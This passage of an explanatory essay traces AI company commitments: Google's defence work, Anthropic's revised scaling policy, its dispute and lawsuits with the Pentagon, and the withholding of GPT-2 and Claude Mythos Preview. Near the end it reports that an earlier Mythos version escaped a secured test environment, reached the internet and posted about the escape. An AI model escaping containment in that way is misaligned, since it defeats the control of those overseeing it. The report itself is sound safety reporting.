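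Competition was not new either, since China had published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 a year before Google made its pledge. Google gave more weight to changes in the technology, which had grown from a niche research topic into something that billions of people use. It did not mention that its commercial rivals had already moved towards defence work. OpenAI removed its ban on military uses in January 2024, and by the end of that year Meta and Anthropic were both offering models to American defence agencies. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The prospect of such work explains the timing at least as well as a geopolitical contest that was already years old.

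### What Anthropic promised in 2023

Anthropic's pledge could have lost the company far more than a few contracts, because it concerned the training of its own models. Anthropic (2023) set out the pledge in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September. The policy assigned models to AI Safety Levels, a system based on the American biosafety rules for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day, and Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed early signs of copying themselves without human help. Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

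Each level required stronger security against theft and stronger safeguards against misuse. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release or both "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with those requirements. The procedure was fairly exact:

1. Anthropic would test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that counts both computing power and better training methods. It would also test every three months.
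2. It aimed to set off the alarm early, with a sixfold safety buffer. A model that narrowly missed the alarm at one test could therefore grow fourfold before the next and still fall short of the dangerous level.
3. If a test set off the alarm and the security measures for the next level were not ready, Anthropic would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious.
4. If the model really was close to the next level, training would not resume until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them.

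Anthropic acknowledged that its pledge to pause might hurt the company. It expected the level 3 requirements to be "difficult, binding constraints" within a year or two and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Customers would keep the models they already had.

In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, Anthropic said it was adopting the policy "unilaterally". It argued that a pause would give it a direct incentive to solve the safety problem, since it could not resume until it had. If other developers adopted similar policies, the company argued, they might compete on safety in a "race to the top".

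In its 2023 policy, Anthropic said it could imagine loosening its restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. It would do so only in consultation with governments, and would publish its case as far as possible. It did not accept ordinary competition as a reason to loosen its restrictions. Anthropic wrote in a footnote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to", and gave avoiding a race to the bottom as its reason.

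### What replaced the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safety standards are now in the second group, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic promises to publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals are "not hard commitments", and a Risk Report every three to six months. The new governance commitments include nothing equivalent to the earlier promise to set money aside for a pause.

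Anthropic still promises, in an appendix, to delay in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match a "highly capable" model of its own, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are. Both promises apply only to highly capable models, defined in version 3.0 as those that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

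So Anthropic no longer promises anything about pausing when a careless competitor is close behind. It promises little when the situation is unclear, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. The first version was meant for exactly these cases, when pausing means giving up a lot.

In April 2026 Anthropic added to the policy that it might also pause in situations the appendix does not cover, and called this mostly a clarification. The July 2026 version, also titled *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), says Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in those situations. It also adds requirements for using the competitor argument. If Anthropic goes ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway, it must publish an analysis of those competitors, describe what it has done to press for regulation, and get the approval of its board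 and of the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that the board consults. Anthropic did pause some of its work later in 2026, as a later section describes.

### The case against pausing alone

Anthropic's argument for the change runs roughly as follows:

1. The danger to the world depends on what all AI developers do together.
2. If one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace".
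3. The developer that pauses falls behind, and loses its ability to do safety research and benefit the public.
4. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause.
5. So a careful developer should not promise to pause regardless of what others do.

Anthropic (2026), in the announcement that accompanied version 3.0, added three practical difficulties. First, its test results were ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Second, the American government had shifted its focus to competitiveness and growth. Third, a company acting alone might be unable to meet the highest security standard, which RAND considers "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security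 agencies.

The argument holds if Anthropic's safety research removes more risk than its models add. Suppose a careless competitor creates a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if Anthropic pauses. If Anthropic continues, its own models add 2 percentage points, but its safety research, which competitors can copy, removes 3. The total falls to 9 per cent, so pausing would be a mistake. If the research removes only 1 point, the total rises to 11 per cent and Anthropic should pause. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company that makes its money from new models is badly placed to estimate them.

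The example also leaves out some effects that favour a pause. A competitor may hurry because Anthropic is close behind it, in which case Anthropic causes some of the competitor's risk by staying in the race. A pause by a leading company might also alarm governments enough to make them act. The length of a pause matters a great deal too, because a developer that stops for two years probably gives up its place at the frontier, but one that stops for three weeks to fix its security hardly does. Anthropic could have promised short pauses unconditionally and kept its reservations for long ones.

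Theft is a bigger problem for the argument. The 2023 policy was partly about the danger of merely possessing a powerful model, because somebody might steal the weights. If Anthropic trains a model that it can't protect from a hostile state, that state may steal a better model than it could have built itself. Continuing to train would then put the most advanced models in careless hands, which is what the argument says a pause would do. Anthropic's point about the highest security standard can therefore support either conclusion, because it shows both that a lone developer might have to stop for a very long time and that it would be dangerous not to stop.

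Every developer can believe that its competitors are more careless than it is, and if they all act on that belief, none of them pauses. Anthropic withdrew its promise because of how it expected other developers to behave, but it acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". It also said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had partly followed its example by adopting broadly similar policies within months of the first version of its own. Having a written policy does not guarantee strong safeguards, however.

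Google's experience with Maven offers some support for Anthropic. The programme continued without Google, and Palantir, a defence software company, became its leading contractor. Google's refusal did not keep AI out of drone surveillance, but it succeeded by the standard of many of the protesters, who had asked for Google itself to stay out. Anthropic applied the same standard in its 2023 footnote, where it considered whether its own models were acceptable. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic considers the risk to the world as a whole, and a lone refusal nearly always looks weaker by that measure.

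### Could Anthropic have seen this coming?

OpenAI had released GPT-4 six months before the first version of the policy. The footnote on other companies' models shows that Anthropic had considered the possibility of dangerous competitors and decided that they would be no excuse.

Anthropic had changed its mind well before 2026. A footnote on page 13 of the May 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor reached a dangerous level without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic's own models "would be small". In return, Anthropic would acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate. The main text still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless adequate safeguards were in place. Few people outside the field can have known that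 a footnote qualified this commitment.

The political change was harder to predict. In its 2026 announcement, Anthropic said it had always expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible for one company, and had hoped governments would be helping by then. That was a reasonable hope in the autumn of 2023. But in the first version, Anthropic promised to stop if it could not meet the requirements, without making that promise conditional on help from others.

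Anthropic also never had to carry out the most demanding part of its pledge, which was to pause, so it is unknown whether it would have done so. It introduced the level 3 safeguards in May 2025 "at reasonable costs", and it rewrote the policy before reaching the levels at which it expected compliance to be very hard. The old policy still had some value, because it made Anthropic build better filters against biological and chemical weapons.

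The argument removes most of the content from a unilateral promise to make large sacrifices that competitors don't make. Such a promise matters only when others are less careful, and under the argument, that is when a developer should not keep it. A company can still promise safeguards that require little sacrifice, publish what it knows about its own risks, and offer to stop if others do. The last resembles an offer to negotiate, and it can be valuable if somebody can check whether the others have stopped. Most people understood Anthropic to have offered something different in 2023.

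### Critics and defenders

Much of the coverage presented the change as a retreat under commercial pressure. Semafor headlined its report "Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development", and the AI policy publication Transformer titled its article "The end of voluntary pauses". Anthropic gave this reading some support when, according to Firstpost, it told *Business Insider* that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. The company was also in a dispute with the Pentagon in the same weeks, but it denied that the two were connected.

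In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the commercial explanation left a lot out but "doesn't seem wrong". He reported that many close observers believed Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some had concluded safety promises from any AI company were worthless. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, claimed he had been right all along to call the policy empty. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post asked where Yudkowsky had said so beforehand.

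The most detailed defence was *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong by an Anthropic insider writing in a personal capacity. The writer pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it was "binding ourselves to the mast". A critic on LessWrong replied that this was more than an impression. He recalled more than a dozen times when employees had told him that the policy did bind them, and had contrasted it with vaguer promises.

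If he is right, the fine print is a poor defence. A company that lets its staff describe a revisable policy as binding gets the trust people would give a binding one, so it has little reason to complain when they feel misled. The employees may still have believed what they said, since most of them did not write the policy and its main text supported their reading better than the footnotes did.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund preferred an honest statement of what a company will do to a pledge it won't keep, but worried that other developers might use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both points seem right. The second is awkward for Anthropic's argument that a good example can start a race to the top, because withdrawing the example may help to end that race.

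### Two kinds of competitor

Google and Anthropic both argued that the world had changed since they made their pledges, and that holding back would benefit worse actors. Both gave up a firm rule about their own conduct and now rely more on their own judgment of overall benefits and risks. Outsiders could have caught Google building a weapon in 2019, but it is much harder for them to show that Google has misjudged a weapon's benefits.

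Anthropic was more open than Google about its change. It acknowledged that version 3.0 departed from the earlier policy, listed what had failed and published the old versions alongside the new one. This invited worse headlines than Google's approach would have, but gave critics an argument they could examine step by step.

The companies also had different competitors in mind. Google wanted democracies to stay ahead of other countries, which is close to a national-interest justification, though it appeals to a group of countries and to their values. Anthropic was worried about developers with weak safeguards, some of which may be American. Its reason is still moral, since it claims that pausing alone would leave everybody less safe. But if governments imposed the same strict safeguards on every frontier developer, Anthropic would have no argument left for refusing to pause. Google named no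 condition under which it would give up weapons work again, and the rivalry it cited may never end.

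## Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms, 2026

Anthropic's loosened safety policy took effect on 24 February 2026. That day, Amodei met Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The company kept them, and the government responded by trying to cut it off from federal agencies and defence contractors.

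### The contract and the ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin, gives the fullest account of the relationship. The Pentagon granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the $200 million agreement of July 2025 was to run for two years. Military users had looser rules than ordinary customers and could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. Their usage policy always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could enforce these two limits only through the contract, since it could neither see nor block the military's requests to Claude.

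In autumn 2025, Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put a similar clause into every AI contract, so Anthropic was now asking for an exception to a general policy. The order appeared under a heading that called for "Hard-Nosed Realism" instead of "Utopian Idealism".

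At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. He also said he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei later pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to national security.

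Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence. The formal letter, which arrived on 4 March, was much narrower. Amodei (2026) told customers in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the letter covered their use of Claude only as a direct part of the department's contracts.

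### What Anthropic said, and to whom

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, combined several kinds of reason, which would lapse under different conditions:

| Amodei's argument | Kind of reason | When it would lapse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Using AI to defend the United States and other democracies has "existential importance" | National interest and democratic values | Never, but it is a reason to supply the military |
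| Mass domestic surveillance is "incompatible with democratic values" | Moral | Never, as he worded it |
| Some of it is legal only because "the law has not yet caught up" | Moral, with an appeal to future law | If Congress closed the gaps |
| Today's models are "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons | Technical | When models improve |
| Anthropic won't knowingly endanger "America's warfighters and civilians" | Moral and national interest, resting on the technical claim | When models improve |
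| Such weapons need oversight and guardrails that "don't exist today" | Technical and procedural | When somebody builds them |

The two refusals therefore differ more than the phrase "red lines" suggests, because only the one on surveillance has no end date. Amodei called partly autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy, said that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical", and offered to help the department make them more reliable. His objection to fully autonomous weapons was a version of "not ready yet", whereas Google in 2018 had ruled out weapons however well they worked.

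Amodei explained that refusal by pointing out that the government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of anyone's life, and do so for everyone. He would not accept a promise to stay within the law because the law allows these purchases.

Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) calls mass domestic surveillance of Americans "a violation of fundamental rights". The company supports lawful foreign intelligence work, and its limit on surveillance protects only Americans, so a German might ask why the same right does not protect Germans. One answer is that a government can use domestic surveillance against its own voters and opponents, which threatens democracy in a way that spying abroad does not. Anthropic didn't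 say this explicitly. It was addressing an American government and public, and probably saw little to gain by defending foreigners' privacy to Hegseth.

Amodei used much of his statement to defend Anthropic against the charge of disloyalty. He listed its work on classified networks and said the company had given up "several hundred million dollars" by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party.

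Amodei's private arguments were more technical. In emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, he warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He presented the limits as based on what Anthropic knew about its models, "not second-guessing" the military's expertise. Anthropic later told the court that dropping them would contradict its "deeply held values". Both reasons can be sincere, but a negotiator who had read only the technical one might reasonably have expected the objection to weaken as the models improved.

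The refusal is stronger evidence of Anthropic's sincerity than anything the company had done before. Anthropic knew the threatened penalty two days before it answered. It stood to lose the $200 million agreement, and it later estimated that the full set of restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". A company that cared only about sales would probably have signed, though it might have refused if it expected enough admiration from customers and recruits. The government said that publicity was the purpose of the refusal.

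### The government's reply

Trump and Hegseth made three charges in their posts of 27 February, the main one about authority. Trump wrote that the commander-in-chief should decide how the military fights, and accused the company of trying to make the department obey Anthropic's terms of service "instead of our Constitution". Hegseth said the company wanted "veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and that those decisions did not belong to "unelected tech executives".

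They also claimed that Anthropic was putting American lives at risk. That would be a serious national-interest reason, but neither named an operation that the limits had impeded, and Anthropic said it knew of no mission they had affected. Duffy notes in *Anthropic's Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility* that within hours of the announcement, the United States and Israel began bombing Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools. The government could say that this made dependence on the company more alarming, but the use of the tools is hard to reconcile with Trump's statement that "We don't need it, we don't want it".

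The remaining charge was ideological. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company", and Hegseth dismissed its position as "corporate virtue-signaling". Neither remark addressed Anthropic's arguments about unreliable weapons or purchased data. With these remarks, the two men signaled to Trump's supporters which side to take and portrayed the refusal as a performance. The insults in their posts later became some of the best evidence in court that the government was punishing Anthropic for its opinions.

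Michael gave a security rationale in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after both posts. He argued that models are easy to manipulate, that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". In court the government retreated from the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other company's black box, which left its distrust of Anthropic as the remaining argument.

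There was limited evidence for the charge of a veto. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If so, officers might have had to call the company during a crisis, an idea they understandably disliked. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation. Nobody showed that the company had tried to stop it, and Amodei told the department before the designation that he had no objection.

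### May a company refuse its own government?

The democratic objection is stronger than Hegseth's version of it. Voters elect the president and Congress, who answer to them and to the courts for how the country spies and fights, but they didn't elect Amodei and can't vote him out. By his own account, some of the surveillance he refused to support is legal, so he was asking the government to accept a stricter rule than the one Congress wrote in order to use his product.

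The two limits may be sensible, but another supplier could use the same freedom to forbid using its software to defend Taiwan. The more a country's policy depends on its suppliers' consciences, the less control its voters have over it. AI makes this worse because few companies build frontier models, and an army that has planned around one model can't replace it quickly.

Amodei accepted much of this. He wrote that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", that it was entitled to choose other contractors, and that Anthropic would help it switch. The department's freedom to switch is also the main answer to the objection. A veto stops the government from doing something, whereas a refusal to sell only stops it from doing that thing with the seller's product. Hegseth had said he had many other vendors. Anthropic had also set its limits from the start, rather than tightening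 them once the military depended on Claude, and it was the department that wanted to change them.

An elected government also has lawful ways to insist on its terms. Congress could set rules for military AI, and the president could have invoked the Defense Production Act and defended that decision in court. Hegseth raised the possibility of using the Act, then banned Anthropic's product instead. The constitutional authority that he and Trump invoked has limits, some of which are meant to protect citizens from surveillance by elected officials.

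The objection shows that Congress, not Anthropic, ought to settle these questions permanently, but not that a company must sell on any lawful terms until Congress acts. Still, the right to refuse is easiest to defend when another company will sell. If every frontier developer kept the same two limits, their separate refusals would together come close to the veto that Hegseth described.

### OpenAI signs

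OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the night of 27 February. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Pentagon shared OpenAI's opposition to domestic mass surveillance and its insistence on human responsibility for the use of force, and that the contract reflected both. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It argued that existing laws and Pentagon policies, which the contract cited, already ruled out the worst uses, and that it could add protection by running the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and involving security-cleared staff. Altman also asked the Pentagon to offer every AI company the same terms.

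OpenAI claimed to have kept much the same principles while respecting elected authority. Whether it had kept them depends on the gap Amodei identified. If buying Americans' data in bulk is legal, a contract that forbids only illegal surveillance permits it. Within days, OpenAI amended the agreement to say more explicitly that the department would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, which suggests that the first text left room for doubt. Altman admitted that the hurried deal had looked opportunistic.

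In a message to staff that leaked on 4 March, Amodei called OpenAI's protections "safety theater" and some of its messaging "straight up lies". He also wrote that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not supported Trump. He apologised the next day for the tone and said the message did not reflect his considered views. The leak weakened his portrayal of Anthropic as a respectful supplier with two narrow concerns, and the government cited it in court.

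Most employees at rival companies who spoke up took Anthropic's side. Hundreds at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter urging their employers to keep the same two limits. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief that employees of both companies filed in a personal capacity. These employees had less effect than the Google staff who protested against Maven in 2018, since OpenAI kept its contract.

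Consumers could support the refusal at no risk, and they downloaded Claude in such numbers that it topped Apple's US chart of free apps that weekend. Business customers were more nervous, because contractors might lose their own government work. Over a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to express what the company described to the court as "deep fear, confusion, and doubt", and one partner switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

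It is harder to say how the wider public judged the dispute. Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, called the two limits "commonsense policies that vast majorities of Americans support" in *Ranking Member Coons statement on Pentagon–Anthropic dispute* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2026). Even if he is right about the limits, a voter can oppose mass surveillance and still think that a company should not set rules for the military. A poll would have to ask about the limits and the company's role separately to show which side the public favored.

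### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because Hegseth had used two laws. They reached opposite results:

| | California district court | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law | Title 10, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| Whose interference counts as a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
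| Why did the government act? | Largely to punish Anthropic's public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the government, 25 September, by two votes to one |

In California, Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled against them in August. She held that the government had retaliated against protected speech, denied Anthropic a hearing and misused a law meant for saboteurs. She relied heavily on what officials did at the time. On 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin accepted that the department may choose any vendor it likes, but she objected to the punishment of Anthropic.

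The appeals court in Washington asked only whether Hegseth's judgment of the risk was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence satisfied the majority. Researchers at one agency had asked Claude questions that it would not answer, and Anthropic had indicated that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The first piece of evidence is weak, because the agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked with it to fix the problem. The majority still thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse requests during a battle. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she read this law, too, as requiring malice.

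The courts could differ about the two laws without contradicting each other, but they directly disagreed about the motive for the designation. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* reports that the majority found no connection between the designation and Anthropic's advocacy of AI safety. Lin's reading fits the insults and the timing better. Michael himself listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum as one reason its risk had grown.

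The Washington ruling matters more for other companies because it lets the government treat a supplier as a security risk over the limits it puts on its own product, even without suspecting sabotage. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* warns that the government could use the law against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with government operations. If it did, a developer with moral objections to some military uses would do better not to sell to the Pentagon at all than to sell with conditions.

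Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a supporting brief by 17 former officials, including Jake Sullivan, who had championed the chip controls. They used the government's own language, arguing that punishing safeguards would deprive the government of access to advanced AI while it competes with China. Foretek (2026), in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, reports that Catholic theologians defended the company's position as consistent with church teaching.

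*'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (Foretek, 2026) reports that a Trump-aligned think tank sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier models. Developers that publicly warn about their technology should perhaps expect governments to cite those warnings too.

On 18 November the administration opposed a rehearing. Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings before. In the meantime the department could keep Claude out of its contracts, but Lin's permanent injunction blocked the broader measures.

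### The blacklisted company's new model

On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would share Claude Mythos Preview for defensive cybersecurity work, after briefing senior government officials. The next day the appeals court refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. It weighed what it called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the needs of a military at war.

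Nine days after that, Amodei and senior White House officials had what Anthropic called "productive and constructive" talks about working together on Mythos. Lin cites news reports from around the same time that the White House budget office was preparing rules to let agencies use the model. According to those reports, the National Security Agency, which is part of the department that had declared Anthropic a risk, was starting to deploy it, as was NASA.

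Officials could defend both policies, because a model that searches for software flaws under supervision does not have to be trusted as much as one that helps run a battle, and a government can use a supplier while trying not to depend on it. But Michael had described the company as hostile and able to tamper with its own models, which would make it a strange choice to help secure the country's networks. Lin noted that the government offered no evidence to explain that choice.

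Mythos also made Anthropic's position harder to defend. In February Amodei could say that a government that disliked his terms was free to buy elsewhere. That argument is weaker when officials want a model because they think no other is as good. The White House soon had its own views on who else should get access to Mythos, and Anthropic and the government argued over whether the company was sharing the model too widely.

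## Models called too dangerous to release: GPT-2 in 2019 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

OpenAI held back its language model GPT-2 in 2019, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Three of the seven people who wrote OpenAI's announcement, Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, later co-founded Anthropic. Journalists described both models as "too dangerous to release", although neither company used that phrase in its announcement. Anthropic gave a different reason from OpenAI's, and outsiders could check much more of it, but the warning about Mythos was easy to dismiss as the same trick because GPT-2 had done little visible harm.

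### GPT-2 and the fear of fake text

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence, the model could often continue coherently for a page or more. In KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), a former OpenAI intern recalled searching an earlier model's output in late 2016 for a single sentence that sounded plausible in context. The same writer was "pretty shocked" by GPT-2's story about English-speaking unicorns. GPT-2 also made odd mistakes, such as describing fires that burned under water.

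On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold the full GPT-2 model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training code and data. It published a technical paper and a version less than a tenth of that size. OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. This was a moral justification, since such text can harm readers in any country.

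OpenAI called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the model, so withholding it could only reduce the number of groups that had it at first and give people time to talk. OpenAI wanted AI researchers to use that time to work out publication norms, or shared expectations about when to withhold risky work. Biologists and security researchers had debated such norms for years. OpenAI set no condition for releasing the full model, but promised to discuss its strategy again in six months.

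In May it adopted staged release and published the next size up. Each later stage came with some new findings:

| Stage in 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million parameters | Concern that the full model would help people produce deceptive or abusive text |
| May | 355 million | More risk than the smallest version, but many others could already train something similar |
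| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far" |

(OpenAI's first posts gave the two smaller sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explains that OpenAI left time between stages to study the risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI shared the unreleased versions with four research groups. Researchers at Cornell found that 72 per cent of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had selected the better GPT-2 samples. A centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. In August, OpenAI released a larger model and wrote in the same post that research on the persuasiveness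 of synthetic text had made it more cautious about releasing language models.

By November, Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of each version's text out of 10. The full model scored 6.91 and the 774-million version 6.72, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. This reasoning shows a weakness of staged release, because a developer that compares each version only with the last one it published may find every increase small, even if the total increase is large. The full model's lead over the 355-million version, which scored 6.07, was more than four times its lead over the 774-million version.

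Solaiman and colleagues monitored public forums and found people discussing misuse but no direct misuse, though OpenAI acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The lack of visible misuse was probably due more to the limits of the technology than to OpenAI's caution, because other developers had released larger models since August, though the delay may have helped. Later, more fluent models did make fake articles and phishing emails cheap to produce, which suggests that OpenAI's fear was premature but not foolish.

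### The charge of hype

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described a largely negative reaction among academics, some of whom accused OpenAI of seeking media hype. The Next Web blamed OpenAI for briefing selected journalists under embargo, which produced a burst of alarming stories on the same day. It suggested a duller headline, "OpenAI improves machine learning model for text generator." The digital-rights group EFF took no side on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but criticised the company for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

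Such a charge is hard to answer because the best evidence that a model is dangerous is often the model itself. OpenAI tried to address this by sharing larger versions with its partners, and in May it published about 250,000 samples of each version's output. The samples let outsiders judge the quality of the writing, but not whether anyone would misuse it.

Holding GPT-2 back was also weak evidence of sincerity, because a company that cared only about attention might have done the same. OpenAI sold no products in 2019, so it gave up hardly any revenue, and it gained publicity that could help with recruitment (the announcement ended with a note that it was hiring). Its main loss was goodwill among researchers who expected it to share its work.

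The Gradient, an online AI magazine, published two opposing essays, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, that were partly about the future of the field. The second defended OpenAI's decision to withhold the full model on the grounds that AI research could progress sustainably only if developers considered how people might misuse what they released. This is a better argument for withholding GPT-2 than the model's capabilities. If developers will one day have to hold something back, it helps to practise on a model that can do little damage. But people may take the next warning less seriously if nothing happens after the first one.

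Hugging Face, a company that distributes AI models, and researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington followed OpenAI's example with similar staged releases in 2019. But staged release works only if nobody leaks what the developer is holding back. Stability AI first offered its image model Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, and somebody leaked the weights 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

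The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes how most developers instead came to prefer testing a model, adding safeguards and then releasing it. Anthropic had done the same, so its decision in April 2026 to keep a finished model from the public broke with its own practice.

### Mythos Preview and "defenders first"

The public first heard of Mythos in March 2026, when *Fortune* reported its existence after a data leak. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the model on 7 April, along with an access programme of the same name. The company claimed that Mythos Preview was better than "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software flaws. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

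Anthropic described a few of these flaws in detail. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, and automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times without detecting the flaw. Maintainers had already fixed both flaws, so other experts could examine them without putting anyone at risk.

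Anthropic published cryptographic hashes of the details of many unfixed flaws. A hash is a short code computed from a text. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, so attackers learn nothing about the flaws from it. If Anthropic later publishes the text, readers can compute the hash again, and a match would show that Anthropic had the details in April.

The company also published a system card, a 244-page report on the model's abilities and behaviour, some of it unflattering. The Decoder reports that an earlier version of Mythos Preview escaped from a secured test environment, reached the internet and posted details of its escape on public websites. Anthropic reported that the final version misbehaved less often than earlier Claude models but could do more damage when it did. The company considered these risks manageable with supervision. It said it restricted access because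 of what people might do with the model, not because of these risks.

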